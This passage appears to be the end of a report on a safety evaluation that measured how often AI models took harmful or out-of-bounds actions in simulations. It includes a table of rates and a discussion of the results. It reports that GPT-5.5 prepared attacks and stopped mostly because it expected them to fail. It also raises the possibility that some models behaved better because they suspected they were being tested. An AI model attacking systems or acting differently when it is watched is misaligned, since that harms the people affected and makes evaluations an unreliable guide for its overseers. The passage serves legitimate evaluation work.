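| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared attacks and mostly stopped because it expected them to fail, so it might carry out attacks where they are easier. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack. GPT-6 Astra's score is the hardest to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet.

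Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. The institute points out that the newer models also raised the possibility that they were being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. If they behaved better for that reason, they might behave worse when nothing suggests a test.

More simulations of the same kind won't settle this, because a model that recognises one simulation as a test may also recognise the next. Records of models doing long tasks for real customers would be better evidence, as long as someone other than the developer can examine them. UK AISI is already giving METR the transcripts of the July incident for an independent review.
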